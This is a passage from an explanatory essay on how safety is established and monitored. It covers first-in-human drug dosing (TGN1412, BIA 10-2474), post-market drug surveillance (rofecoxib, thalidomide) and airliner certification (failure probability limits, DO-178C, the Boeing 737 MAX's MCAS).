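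TeGenero's apparently cautious dose was therefore enough to fill nearly every receptor. Filling only 10% would take about 0.001 mg/kg, roughly ninety times less. The calculation is crude, since it assumes that the drug stays in the plasma and ignores how much the receptors take up. But it doesn't assume that monkeys and people react alike. It relies on the same partial knowledge of the mechanism that had reassured TeGenero, but supports a lower dose.

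TeGenero filed for insolvency in July 2006, but a Russian company, TheraMAB, later tested the antibody under the name TAB08. It started healthy volunteers on 0.1 micrograms per kilogram, a thousandth of the London dose, and went no higher than 7 micrograms per kilogram. None of them had a cytokine storm. Their blood levels of interleukin-10, an anti-inflammatory cytokine that regulatory T cells produce, rose. TeGenero's theory may therefore have been right about small doses. TheraMAB went on to test TAB08 in patients with rheumatoid arthritis, but the drug remains experimental.

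### The trial in Rennes

A careful first dose does not protect volunteers from harm that appears later, as a French trial showed in January 2016. The drug, BIA 10-2474, blocked an enzyme that breaks down the body's own cannabis-like substances. Volunteers in Rennes had already taken single doses of up to 100 mg, and others had taken 20 mg a day for ten days, without serious harm. Six men then began taking 50 mg a day. One fell ill on the fifth day, and the next morning staff gave the other five another dose. The first man died a week after falling ill, and four of the others had neurological symptoms, some severe.

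TGN1412 injured the volunteers at Northwick Park by acting on its intended target. BIA 10-2474, the drug tested in Rennes, is suspected of causing harm by acting on something else. Laboratory work published in 2017 showed that it also blocks several other enzymes in human nerve cells, though nobody has proved that this caused the injuries. A much smaller daily dose would already have blocked the intended enzyme almost completely, so the higher doses added risk for little obvious benefit.

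The European Medicines Agency revised its guideline in 2017. The new version covers the whole course of early trials, including how far and how fast investigators may raise the dose. It calls for investigators to set in advance a maximum dose and rules for stopping, and to review the results from each group before they start the next.

### The FDA's plan to replace animal tests

In April 2025 the FDA's *Roadmap to Reducing Animal Testing in Preclinical Safety Studies* cited TGN1412 in its argument for replacing many animal tests, starting with those for antibodies. The agency wants to replace them with tests on human cells, small devices that imitate human organs, and computer models. It aims to make animal studies the exception within three to five years.

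The roadmap's headline statistic is that over 90% of drugs that appear safe and effective in animals never win FDA approval. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because many of those drugs fail for not working well enough, and the figure leaves out the dangerous drugs that animal tests stopped before anyone took them. Fierce Biotech's *FDA celebrates progress to end animal testing* reports that Matthew Bailey, who heads an American association that defends animal research, asked the FDA for the success rate of drugs developed with the new methods alone. A better argument for the new methods is a study, also cited in the roadmap, in which a liver chip identified 87% of the drugs that had injured patients' livers. That result is useful, though the chip missed about one in eight.

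The FDA's progress report *Reducing Animal Testing in Nonclinical Studies* (April 2026) presents TGN1412 as a success for human-based methods. It says that laboratory tests on human blood and immune cells can now predict such reactions. But the title of the paper it cites on TGN1412 calls whole-blood tests "poorly predictive" of the cytokine storm the drug caused. Other versions of the test do better, including some that fix the antibody to a surface, so the FDA's claim holds only for those versions. The report also says that some of the volunteers needed intensive care for months, but the doctors who treated them recorded 21 days at most.

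So far the FDA has cut back some animal tests without abandoning them. The FDA's *Monoclonal Antibodies* (2025), draft guidance from December, says that companies generally don't need animal studies longer than three months for antibodies with a single target, provided they add a broader risk assessment. They need no animal toxicity studies if the antibody has no effect in any test species, or if substantial data on similar antibodies show that animal tests don't predict the harm to people. In May 2026 the FDA proposed similar changes for certain cancer drugs. On 21 September it issued a rule that replaces the term "animal tests" in its regulations with "nonclinical tests". The rule clarifies that companies may use other methods where appropriate, but it doesn't ban animal studies or change the standard of evidence.

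Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, thinks the timetable is probably too optimistic, because nobody has run the studies needed to show that the new methods are at least as good as animal tests. According to Technology Networks' *Experts Urge Caution as FDA Moves Away From Animal Testing*, one alternative she and her co-authors propose is for companies to run both kinds of test side by side until there are enough data to compare them.

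The December draft still leaves companies to decide which animals are informative. It tells them to use a species in which the antibody attaches to its target and has the intended effect, a requirement TeGenero's monkeys would have met. The draft also suggests looking at where the target occurs in the body. Comparing CD28 on monkey and human memory T cells could have exposed the danger before anyone took the drug, but only if someone had thought to check those particular cells.

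## How are the harms that trials miss found after approval?

TGN1412 harmed every man who took it, but most of the harms that trials miss are much rarer. Suppose a drug causes liver failure in one patient in 10,000. By the rule of three, a trial would have to give it to about 30,000 people to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. Most of the trials behind FDA approvals enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less, according to the medical news service MDedge. A single case would also be weak evidence that the drug caused it, since livers sometimes fail for other reasons.

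Regulators rely on monitoring products after release to find harms that earlier testing missed. They call this post-market surveillance or, for medicines, pharmacovigilance.

### What a larger trial would still miss

Some harms take too long to appear during a trial. A six-month trial of any size will miss a cancer that a drug causes after ten years. Others affect only people whom investigators exclude from trials, such as pregnant women, very sick patients and people who take certain other medicines. The antihistamine terfenadine was safe for most people, but the antifungal drug ketoconazole stops the liver from breaking it down. In patients who took both, terfenadine could build up and cause a fatal heart rhythm.

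A trial can also miss a harm because the drug adds cases of an illness that is already common. Suppose 8 in 1,000 middle-aged people have a heart attack or stroke each year, and a painkiller doubles that rate. If 500 people take the painkiller for six months, about four will have a heart attack or stroke, compared with two without it. That difference is too small to tell from chance, yet the drug could harm far more people than one that destroys the liver of 1 in every 10,000 users.

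### Reports from doctors and patients

The oldest form of surveillance is spontaneous reporting. A doctor, pharmacist or patient who suspects that a drug caused an illness reports it to the manufacturer or the regulator. Analysts then search these reports for signals, patterns that suggest an unknown harm.

Reports don't show how many people took a drug without trouble, so analysts can't work out from them how often it causes harm. Instead they often calculate the proportional reporting ratio (PRR), which compares one reaction's share of the reports about a drug with its share of the reports about all other drugs. Here is an imaginary example:

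| | Reports of liver failure | Reports of other reactions | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| New drug | a = 20 | b = 980 | 1,000 |
| All other drugs | c = 500 | d = 99,500 | 100,000 |

PRR = [a/(a + b)] ÷ [c/(c + d)] = (20/1,000) ÷ (500/100,000) = 4

Liver failure makes up 2% of the reports about the new drug and 0.5% of the reports about other drugs. *Signal mining of botulinum toxin type A adverse events* gives a common threshold for a signal: at least three reports, a PRR of at least 2, and a chi-squared value of at least 4. Chance alone would produce a chi-squared value that high less than 5% of the time. The chi-squared value in this example is about 43, so the new drug easily passes. Someone must still investigate, because doctors may have prescribed the drug to people whose livers were already weak.

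Most reactions never reach the database. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a 2006 systematic review by Hazell and Shakir that put under-reporting at about 94%. Even very severe reactions often go unreported. Over six years, Canadian researchers counted 674 cases of toxic epidermal necrolysis, in which the skin comes away in sheets. Only 4% had reached the national monitoring programme.

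Under-reporting doesn't necessarily distort the PRR. If doctors report only 6% of the cases of every reaction to every drug, all four numbers in the table shrink in proportion and the ratio is still 4. But the PRR can miss a harm if doctors overlook one particular reaction to one particular drug. If they had recognised only 2 of those 20 liver failures as possible reactions to the new drug, the PRR would have been about 0.4 and there would have been no signal.

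Too many reports about one drug can also hide a harm caused by another. Suppose a lawsuit over an older drug prompts another 1,500 reports of liver failure. The new drug's PRR falls from 4 to about 1, even though the reports about it haven't changed.

### Rofecoxib

Ordinary anti-inflammatory painkillers such as naproxen block the enzymes COX-1 and COX-2. COX-2 contributes to pain and inflammation, while COX-1 helps protect the stomach lining and helps blood platelets clump together. The American company Merck developed rofecoxib (Vioxx) to block only COX-2 and so relieve pain with fewer stomach ulcers. The FDA approved it in May 1999.

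Merck had already begun a large trial called VIGOR, which compared rofecoxib with naproxen in 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis. *Comparison of Upper Gastrointestinal Toxicity of Rofecoxib and Naproxen* (Bombardier, Laine and colleagues, 2000) reports that rofecoxib worked as hoped, with 2.1 ulcers, bleeds or similar events per 100 patient-years, compared with 4.5 on naproxen. (A hundred patient-years could be 100 people followed for a year or 200 for six months.) But 0.4% of the rofecoxib patients had heart attacks, compared with 0.1% of the naproxen patients.

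Bombardier and colleagues described this as a lower rate on naproxen. Merck argued that naproxen had protected the heart by preventing platelets from clumping, as aspirin does, and that rofecoxib had done no harm. Rofecoxib could also plausibly have caused heart attacks, because blocking COX-2 reduces prostacyclin, a substance that helps prevent clots. The trial could not settle the matter because it had no placebo group.

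Even so, the size of the difference should have raised more doubt about Merck's explanation. Naproxen would have had to prevent about 80% of heart attacks to account for all of it, while aspirin prevents perhaps a third in high-risk patients. But the numbers were small, and the confidence interval was compatible with a reduction of only 30%. The published paper also left out three heart attacks on rofecoxib that happened after a cut-off date, and the journal's editors criticised the omission in 2005.

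The FDA received the VIGOR results in June 2000. In April 2002 Merck added information about the heart risk to the label, and the drug stayed on sale.

The trial that settled the question was about something else. Merck was running APPROVe to find out whether rofecoxib prevented polyps from growing back in the large bowel, and this trial did have a placebo group. In *Cardiovascular Events Associated with Rofecoxib in a Colorectal Adenoma Chemoprevention Trial* (2005), Bresalier, Sandler and colleagues report the results for heart attacks, strokes and other events caused by clots:

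| | Rofecoxib | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,287 | 1,299 |
| Patient-years of follow-up | 3,059 | 3,327 |
| Patients with a confirmed event | 46 | 26 |
| Rate per 100 patient-years | 1.50 | 0.78 |

The risk was 1.92 times as high on rofecoxib, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.19 to 3.11. There was roughly one extra event for every 140 people who took the drug for a year. Merck stopped the trial and withdrew rofecoxib worldwide on 30 September 2004.

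Bresalier and colleagues wrote that the extra risk appeared only after 18 months of treatment, which suggested that short courses were safe. The trial's final analysis, *Cardiovascular events associated with rofecoxib* (2008), counted a slightly different set of events and followed patients after they stopped treatment. It found no substantial change in the relative risk over time, which casts doubt on the safety of short courses.

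More than 80 million people had taken rofecoxib. *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data* (Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues, 2026) mentions a possible toll of 1.3 million extra heart attacks, strokes and similar events. That figure is probably much too high, because it applies the trial's excess of 16 events per 1,000 patients to everyone who ever took the drug. Patients in the trial took it for 2.4 years on average, whereas many people take a painkiller for only a few weeks. In 2005 the FDA scientist David Graham and his colleagues estimated 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

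### Why detection took five years

Doctors had little reason to blame rofecoxib when an elderly patient with arthritis had a heart attack, since such patients often have heart attacks anyway. Patadia, Schuemie and colleagues (2018), in *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?*, searched the World Health Organization's database of suspected side effects, which covers more than 100 countries. The earliest report they found linking rofecoxib to a heart attack dated from late 2003. The number of reports passed their threshold for a signal only in the last quarter of 2004, when the drug was already off the market. They may have missed some earlier reports, because their listed search terms don't include "myocardial infarction" on its own, the usual medical term for a heart attack.

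The database eventually held 2,422 reports of heart attacks in people taking rofecoxib. About 93% of the heart attacks had happened before the withdrawal, but doctors, patients and lawyers reported them only after the risk became public, too late for spontaneous reporting to reveal it.

The trials could have revealed the danger sooner, but the first large one, VIGOR, compared rofecoxib with a drug that might itself protect the heart. It also excluded anyone who was taking aspirin or had had a heart attack in the previous year. Its results gave good reason to run a large placebo-controlled trial of the heart risk, but the FDA did not require one. Merck had a strong financial interest in the explanation that the other drug had protected the heart, and it controlled much of the evidence. *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors* recounts that the published report of another Merck trial of rofecoxib left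 out some participants' deaths.

### Searching medical records

Researchers can look for harms without waiting for anyone to suspect the drug. In a cohort study, they follow people who take a drug and similar people who don't, usually through medical records, and compare how often each group falls ill. If 50,000 people took rofecoxib for a year and 50,000 did not, then at the rates in APPROVe there would be about 750 events in the first group and 390 in the second, a gap too large to be explained by luck. But doctors decide who gets the drug, so the groups may differ in other ways, like the frail and strong patients in the imaginary trial described earlier.

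Moslemzadeh and colleagues used the records of British family doctors to find out how early such methods could have detected rofecoxib's cardiovascular risk. They first compared 3,218 users who had suffered a heart attack, stroke or heart failure with 10,745 similar users who had not. The risk was 18% higher for people currently taking the drug than for those who had stopped more than six months earlier. Three years of records were enough to show an increase.

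They then used a case-crossover design, which compares each patient with themselves at an earlier time. This removes the influence of anything that stays the same, such as genes or a long-standing illness. Patients had been taking rofecoxib in 42% of the three-month periods just before an event, compared with 29% of the earlier periods. With this method, they estimated the increase in risk at 83% and detected it after two years.

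That two-year figure may be optimistic. When use of a drug is growing, patients are more likely to be taking it in the later period, even if it is harmless. Moslemzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that this inflates the estimated risk. Their estimate after two years was nearly a fourfold increase in risk, about twice the relative risk in APPROVe.

They also knew which drug and which harm to look for. A regulator checking 1,000 drugs against 100 illnesses would have 100,000 combinations to test. If none of the drugs caused any of the illnesses, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate would still flag about 5,000 of them. Patadia and colleagues did use a method designed to scan many drugs at once, and it showed a signal for rofecoxib in 2000 in records from four European countries. But the method didn't correct for other differences between patients, and waiting for records could have delayed the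 signal by another year.

In 2008 the FDA began building Sentinel, a system for such searches. Insurers and other organisations keep their own records, run analyses that the FDA sends them and return the results. By 2016 the system covered 178 million people. If 1% of them took a drug that destroys the liver of one user in 10,000, the records should contain about 178 cases.

Reports are needed even when researchers can search medical records. *Barriers to Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting Among Physicians, Nurses, and Pharmacists* (2026) points out that many signals still begin with a clinician who thinks an event is worth reporting. This is especially true of strange new illnesses, which may have no diagnostic code and which researchers may not think to search for.

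### How often problems appear late

Rofecoxib harmed unusually many people, but serious problems often come to light after approval. In *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (2017), Downing, Shah and colleagues tracked all 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. By early 2017, 71 of them (32%) had at least one new safety problem that led to a withdrawal, a boxed warning (the most prominent kind on a label) or a public safety communication from the FDA. The median time from approval to the first of these actions was 4.2 years. Only three of the actions were withdrawals, so in nearly every case the FDA concluded that doctors could keep using the drug with better information.

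Problems were about twice as common among drugs with accelerated approval, which the FDA grants on early evidence such as a shrinking tumour. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval* (2026) reports safety actions for 36 of 52 cancer drugs (69%) approved this way from 2011 to 2020. This figure isn't comparable with the 32% for all new drugs, because it includes less serious label changes.

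The most dangerous drugs tend to leave the market early. Among drugs that the FDA approved between 1975 and 1999, Karen Lasser and colleagues found that half of the withdrawals came within two years of a drug's introduction. When they counted boxed warnings as well as withdrawals, half came within seven years. Rofecoxib was a slow case, staying on sale for more than five years before its withdrawal. About 4% of new drugs eventually leave the market because of serious harms that trials missed, according to a Canadian study cited by Moslemzadeh and colleagues.

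### New systems in 2025 and 2026

In August 2025 the FDA began publishing adverse event reports on drugs daily instead of quarterly. On 11 March 2026 it launched the Adverse Event Monitoring System, which is to replace seven databases. The old databases handled about 6 million reports a year on products ranging from vaccines to pet food. The FDA says the old systems "created blind spots" and that the new one will save about $120 million over five years.

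Outside researchers can now spot a pattern sooner, but only if somebody has reported it. *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Morgan Lewis, notes that the new system's launch doesn't change what companies must submit. The system also doesn't by itself make doctors report more, so it would hardly have helped with rofecoxib before 2003.

Surveillance is likely to matter more if the FDA approves more drugs after a single trial, because fewer patients will have taken each drug before approval. Since 2007 the FDA has also been able to require companies to study a safety concern after approval, which it could not do when the VIGOR results came in.

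### Why society can tolerate late discoveries

A drug usually harms only the person who takes it, so the number of people harmed grows no faster than the number who use it. Use tends to grow gradually. In the European records that Patadia and colleagues examined, patients took rofecoxib for about 5,600 person-years in all of 2000 and nearly 9,000 in the first three months of 2004. If regulators had acted on a signal in 2001, most of those patients would never have taken the drug.

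Patients also see doctors, who can recognise an unexpected illness and report it. When a regulator or company decides a drug is too dangerous, pharmacies can stop selling it within days and patients can stop taking it. Stopping usually ends the danger, although people who had taken rofecoxib may have remained at higher risk for a year afterwards.

Thalidomide shows what can happen when these safeguards are weak. The German company Grünenthal began selling it in 1957, marketing it as a very safe sedative that West Germans could buy without a prescription. Doctors in many countries soon gave it to pregnant women for morning sickness. The drug did little visible harm to most of these women, but taking it between about the third and fifth weeks after conception could stop a baby's limbs from forming. Doctors usually discovered the damage only at birth, about eight months later, when few would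 think to ask whether the mother had taken a sedative.

West Germany had no national system for collecting reports, so doctors who saw one or two babies with missing limbs could not easily learn that colleagues elsewhere were seeing the same thing. From 1959 doctors told Grünenthal that thalidomide was damaging adult patients' nerves, but the company kept selling it. In November 1961 Widukind Lenz, a paediatrician in Hamburg who had been questioning the mothers of affected babies, warned Grünenthal that thalidomide was the likely cause. The company withdrew the drug in West Germany less than two weeks later.

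By then the drug had injured roughly 10,000 babies worldwide, many of whom died soon after birth. The withdrawal worked, but affected babies continued to be born in West Germany until the summer of 1962 because women who had already taken the drug were still pregnant. Several countries set up national reporting systems during the 1960s, and the World Health Organization began pooling their reports in 1968.

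## What does an aircraft's certificate rest on?

Problems discovered after approval are harder to tolerate in aviation than in medicine, because a design fault in an airliner can kill everyone on board and may be present in every aircraft of the same type. Aviation authorities therefore want very strong assurance before an airliner carries passengers, and most of it comes from sources other than flight tests.

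Manufacturers test aircraft physically, by bending the wings and flying prototypes to their limits. They also have to analyse what would happen if parts of each system failed, and show how rigorously they specified, wrote and checked the software. Once the aircraft is in service, regulators and accident investigators look for anything the manufacturers missed.

### Bending wings and flying prototypes

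American rules require an airliner's structure to hold for at least three seconds under 1.5 times the greatest load expected in service. Manufacturers usually check this by pulling the wings of a full-size airframe upward, and some keep pulling until a wing breaks. A Boeing 777 wing broke at 1.54 times the greatest expected load in 1995. An Airbus A380 wing broke just short of 1.5 times that load in 2006, and Airbus strengthened the design.

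Engineers can break one wing and apply the result to hundreds of others because they understand why wings break. A wing that holds at 150% of the expected load will also hold at 140%, and factory controls keep later wings close to the one tested. The test provides behavioural evidence, but engineers need mechanistic knowledge to choose the loads and to extend the result to loads they never applied. They cannot extend software tests to untested inputs in this way, because software's behaviour does not vary smoothly.

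In flight tests, pilots check how the aircraft stalls, how it climbs with one engine shut down and whether it shakes dangerously at high speed. A test programme typically lasts a few thousand hours. By the rule of three, 3,000 hours without a catastrophic failure would only support the claim that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 per hour. The limit for catastrophic failures of an aircraft's systems is a million times lower, so manufacturers need other evidence that the systems meet it.

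### Where one in a billion comes from

That limit is part of 14 CFR 25.1309, a rule that covers most of an airliner's equipment, from its electrical supply to its flight controls. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American aviation regulator, explains how to comply in advisory circular 25.1309-1B, *System Design and Analysis* (2024). The circular isn't binding, so a manufacturer may propose another method.

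Engineers start by listing each system's functions and asking what would happen if each one stopped or went wrong. They then sort these failure conditions by severity. The worse the effect, the rarer the condition has to be:

| Severity | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | No limit |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 10^-3 |
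| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | 10^-5 |
| Hazardous | Crew may be unable to do their tasks properly, a few serious or fatal injuries | 10^-7 |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 10^-9 |

The figure of 10^-9, or one in a billion, goes back to British regulators who were working on Concorde in the 1960s. They estimated that severe accidents happened about once in every million flight hours and that faults in aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them. For Concorde, they wanted such faults to cause no more than one severe accident in 10 million hours. Adding up the risk from every possible fault was impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

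10^-6 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 10^-9

None of these numbers was precise, and the 100 was little more than a convenient assumption. The FAA adopted the result in 1982 and has kept it because aircraft designed this way have had an acceptable service record.

A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, would fly 90 million hours. A failure condition exactly at the limit of 10^-9 per flight hour would have about a 9% chance of ever occurring in that fleet. With 100 such conditions, there would be about nine accidents on average. The FAA says the probability figures are not goals for the accident rate, and it doesn't accept a calculated 10^-9 as sufficient if experience suggests that the failure can happen.

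The rule also bans designs in which a single failure would be catastrophic. Engineers have to assume that any part may fail during a flight, however reliable it is, and design the aircraft to survive. The FAA makes an exception only if any experienced person would agree that the failure will not happen, and manufacturers cannot use probabilities to argue this. The ban partly protects against errors in the probability calculations, because an aircraft that can survive the loss of any one part does not depend on an estimate of how often that part fails.

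### When two failures are really one

Engineers use a fault tree to calculate the probability of a combination of failures. They put the accident at the top and work down through the failures that could lead to it. If either of two failures would be enough, they add the probabilities (a good approximation when both are small). If both have to happen, they multiply the probabilities, provided the failures are independent.

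Suppose two channels can each control the rudder, and the aircraft is lost only if both fail. Each fails with probability 10^-5 in an hour of flight, and both are working at takeoff. If they fail independently, the probability of losing both during a one-hour flight is

10^-5 × 10^-5 = 10^-10

That is ten times better than the limit. Now suppose that 1% of each channel's failures come from something that disables both, such as a leak that soaks both sets of wiring. The probability becomes

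(0.99 × 10^-5)^2 + 0.01 × 10^-5 ≈ 10^-10 + 10^-7 ≈ 10^-7

The shared 1% makes the system a thousand times more likely to fail, which puts its failure rate at 100 times the limit. A third channel would hardly help if the same leak could reach it. To meet the limit, the engineers would have to show that at most about one failure in 10,000 is shared, which is hard to do from test data because tests produce so few failures.

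The FAA therefore treats multiple failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent. In this example, the leak would violate the ban on catastrophic single failures, whatever its probability. To find such connections, engineers examine each zone of the aircraft for equipment that could damage other equipment nearby. They also study events that could reach several systems, such as fires and bursting tyres, and look for mistakes in design or maintenance that could affect every channel. These analyses provide mechanistic evidence because they depend on knowing where the pipes and wires run.

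Hidden failures cause a similar problem. If one rudder channel can fail unnoticed and mechanics check it only every 1,000 hours, the chance that it has failed by the time of the next check is about 1%. The risk of losing both channels is then 10^-2 × 10^-5 = 10^-7 per hour. To reduce that risk to 10^-9, mechanics would have to check the channel every 10 hours, or the designers would have to add a warning light. American rules did not specifically limit such pairs of failures until September 2024, when the FAA's rule *System Safety Assessments* (2024) took effect, more than four years after Europe adopted a similar requirement.

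These calculations also leave out deliberate attacks, so a figure of 10^-9 does not include the risk of sabotage. Engineers must consider "external events" such as gusts, ice, lightning and birds, but the FAA says the term does not cover "sabotage or other similar intentional acts". Engineers can multiply probabilities when events are independent, as a lightning strike and an earlier channel failure are, but multiplying the failure rates of two channels makes no sense if a saboteur can disable both together. Other rules deal with bombs and cockpit doors, and the FAA lists separate industry standards for the security of aircraft electronics.

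### Software without a failure rate

Engineers can estimate how often a pump breaks by counting failures among thousands of similar pumps. Pumps break because they wear out or because individual ones have flaws. Software doesn't wear out, but it fails in situations that somebody specified or programmed wrongly, and every copy fails in the same way. If both rudder channels run the same program, multiplying their failure rates doesn't give the chance that both will fail. Testing would take far too long to show that the failure rate is low enough.

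The FAA distinguishes errors, which are mistakes in requirements, design or code, from the failures they can cause. It accepts that nobody can test every state of a complex system, so it relies on development assurance, which is confidence based on how rigorously people specified, built, reviewed and tested the system.

For software, the usual standard is DO-178C, published in 2011 by RTCA, an American standards body. It sets a level according to the worst thing that an error in the software could cause. The level determines how many objectives the developers have to meet and how thoroughly their tests must exercise the code:

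| Level | Worst effect of an error | Objectives | Required coverage of the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | Every condition within each decision |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | Every outcome of each decision |
| C | Major | 62 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | None |
| E | No safety effect | 0 | None |

DO-178C assigns no failure rate to any software level, so Level A does not mean that the software fails less than once in a billion hours. It also warns against using the levels as if they were hardware failure rates. In a fault tree, engineers assign failure rates to the computer's circuits and power supply, and treat its software as correct if the team met the objectives.

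The objectives include tracing, in which developers link each requirement for the aircraft system to more detailed software requirements, then to the code that implements them and the tests that check it. They follow the links in both directions to find missing code and code that no requirement calls for. The team has to explain or remove the extra code because it may do something nobody asked for.

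The testers write their tests from the requirements and then measure how much of the code those tests have exercised. Level A demands modified condition/decision coverage, which means showing that each condition in a decision can change the result by itself. Suppose a program raises the spoilers, panels that reduce a wing's lift after landing. It should raise them if the aircraft's weight is on both main landing legs or its wheels are spinning, and the pilot has also armed the spoilers. There are eight possible combinations of these conditions, but four tests are enough:

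| Test | Weight on both legs | Wheels spinning | Spoilers armed | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | No | Yes | Raise |
| 2 | No | No | Yes | Do not raise |
| 3 | No | Yes | Yes | Raise |
| 4 | Yes | No | No | Do not raise |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in the weight on the legs, tests 2 and 3 only in whether the wheels are spinning, and tests 1 and 4 only in whether the pilot has armed the spoilers. If a programmer reversed the comparison for wheel speed, so that the program treated stationary wheels as spinning, it would fail tests 2 and 3 but still pass tests 1 and 4. Those two tests produce both outcomes, so they would satisfy the weaker requirement for level B on their own. With ten conditions, 11 tests can be enough, compared with 1,024 possible combinations.

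Coverage measures only the code that exists, so it can't reveal a condition that the programmer left out. Tracing should catch that omission, but neither method will find a mistake in the requirements themselves. In 1993 an Airbus A320 landed on a wet runway in Warsaw, and one main leg touched down about nine seconds before the other. The wheels skidded over the water without spinning fast enough for the software to detect a landing, so the spoilers and other braking systems started late. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway and two people died, although the software had done what its specification required.

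Investigators have rarely, if ever, traced a fatal airliner crash to code that departed from its requirements. That record is the best evidence that development assurance works, but it can't show how much each of the 71 objectives contributes or whether the same methods would work as well for very different software.

### Learning from accidents

Accident investigators usually have much better evidence than a doctor who reports a suspected drug reaction. Flight recorders preserve the crew's voices and hundreds of measurements from the aircraft. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which is independent of the FAA, investigates accidents and recommends changes. The FAA can then issue an airworthiness directive, a binding order to inspect, modify or restrict every aircraft of the type.

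The process can be slow. The rudders of two Boeing 737s probably jammed and then moved the wrong way, causing crashes in 1991 and 1994 that killed 157 people. In 1999 the NTSB recommended that future airliners have a reliable backup for moving the rudder. The FAA ordered a redesign for existing 737s in 2002, and in 2024 it issued a rule that it said addressed the 1999 recommendation, among others.

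### How MCAS worked

The most serious recent failure of certification involved a later version of the same aircraft, the Boeing 737 MAX. Its larger engines tended to push the nose up further when the aircraft was already flying at a high angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. If that angle becomes too high, the wing stalls and loses lift. Boeing changed the aircraft's shape slightly and added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

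MCAS operated when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) explains that pilots could stop or reverse its movements with switches on their control wheels. But if the measured angle was still too high five seconds after they released the switches, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, one on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one on each flight. A false reading from that sensor could set off MCAS repeatedly. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, compares this design with an earlier version of MCAS on a military tanker. The tanker's version used at least two sensors and acted only once per activation, and pilots could stop it by pulling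 back on the stick.

MCAS also became more powerful during development. At first it could move the stabiliser by up to 0.6 degrees and worked only at higher speeds. In March 2016, a year before the FAA certified the aircraft, Boeing extended it to lower speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees.

### Why Boeing thought one sensor was enough

Boeing classified an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major". A major failure condition may occur up to once in 100,000 flight hours, and the ban on single failures does not apply to it. If Boeing had classified the activation as catastrophic, relying on one sensor would have been unacceptable. After making MCAS more powerful, Boeing rechecked the classification in a simulator and left it unchanged.

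The classification relied on Boeing's assumptions that pilots would notice the movement quickly, counter it with the controls and, if it continued, recognise a runaway stabiliser. They would then follow a memorised procedure that includes switching off the stabiliser's electric motor. The NTSB found these assumptions consistent with FAA rules and guidance.

Boeing had tested pilots' reactions to the hazard in a simulator. It moved the stabiliser as MCAS would, but did not simulate the faulty sensor behind the movement. In a real aircraft, the same false reading could also set off speed and altitude warnings and start the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall. The pilots' reactions were behavioural evidence, but the test left out the warnings that made the failure hard to recognise, so it was much easier than the problem the crews later faced.

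In another simulator session, in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to MCAS and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing recorded this in internal documents from 2015 onward, along with a typical reaction time of about 4 seconds. According to the House committee, Boeing never told the FAA about the slow response, since no specific rule required it to.

An imaginary calculation shows how much depends on the pilots. Suppose the sensor gives a dangerously false reading once in 100,000 hours, and one crew in 100 fails to respond in time:

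10^-5 × 10^-2 = 10^-7 fatal accidents per hour

That would be 100 times the limit for a catastrophic failure. To meet the limit, at most one crew in 10,000 could fail to respond, and Boeing had far too few simulator sessions to show that. If an analyst assumes that every crew will respond correctly, the calculation omits this risk.

### Who checked the analysis

The FAA lets approved manufacturers' employees do much of its certification work. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of the MAX's 91 certification plans to Boeing. FAA staff at first kept approval of the stabiliser's safety analysis, which covered MCAS, but they handed that approval over to Boeing in December.

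Some delegation is hard to avoid, since Boeing's engineers know the aircraft best. In December 2015, a Boeing employee authorized to act for the FAA raised the right concern, asking whether a single faulty sensor could cause trouble with MCAS. Boeing engineers and pilots discussed false readings again in June 2016 and decided that crews could manage the problem without a redesign.

But Boeing also had commercial reasons to make MCAS seem unimportant. It wanted pilots of the older 737 to be able to fly the MAX without simulator training. According to the minutes of a 2013 meeting, emphasising MCAS as a new function might have a "greater certification and training impact", so staff planned to describe it outside the company as an addition to an existing system. In March 2016 the FAA agreed to let Boeing leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The official who agreed did not know that Boeing had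 just approved a more powerful version.

Boeing says it told regulators many times about the expansion of MCAS and that FAA staff saw the new version in flight tests. An international review quoted by the House committee found that the FAA knew about MCAS, but that the information reached separate groups in fragments and Boeing had not updated some of the certification documents. FAA staff were therefore in a poor position to question a classification made before the aircraft had carried passengers.

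### Two accidents

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta with a sensor that read about 20 degrees too high. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS began pushing the nose down. The crew countered it more than 20 times, but at the end they did not counter it fully, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

The same aircraft had the same fault on its previous flight. A different crew, who did not know about MCAS, switched off the stabiliser's motor, continued to their destination and landed safely. The procedure that Boeing expected pilots to use could therefore work, but even this crew took some time to find it, and their success did not show that other crews would.

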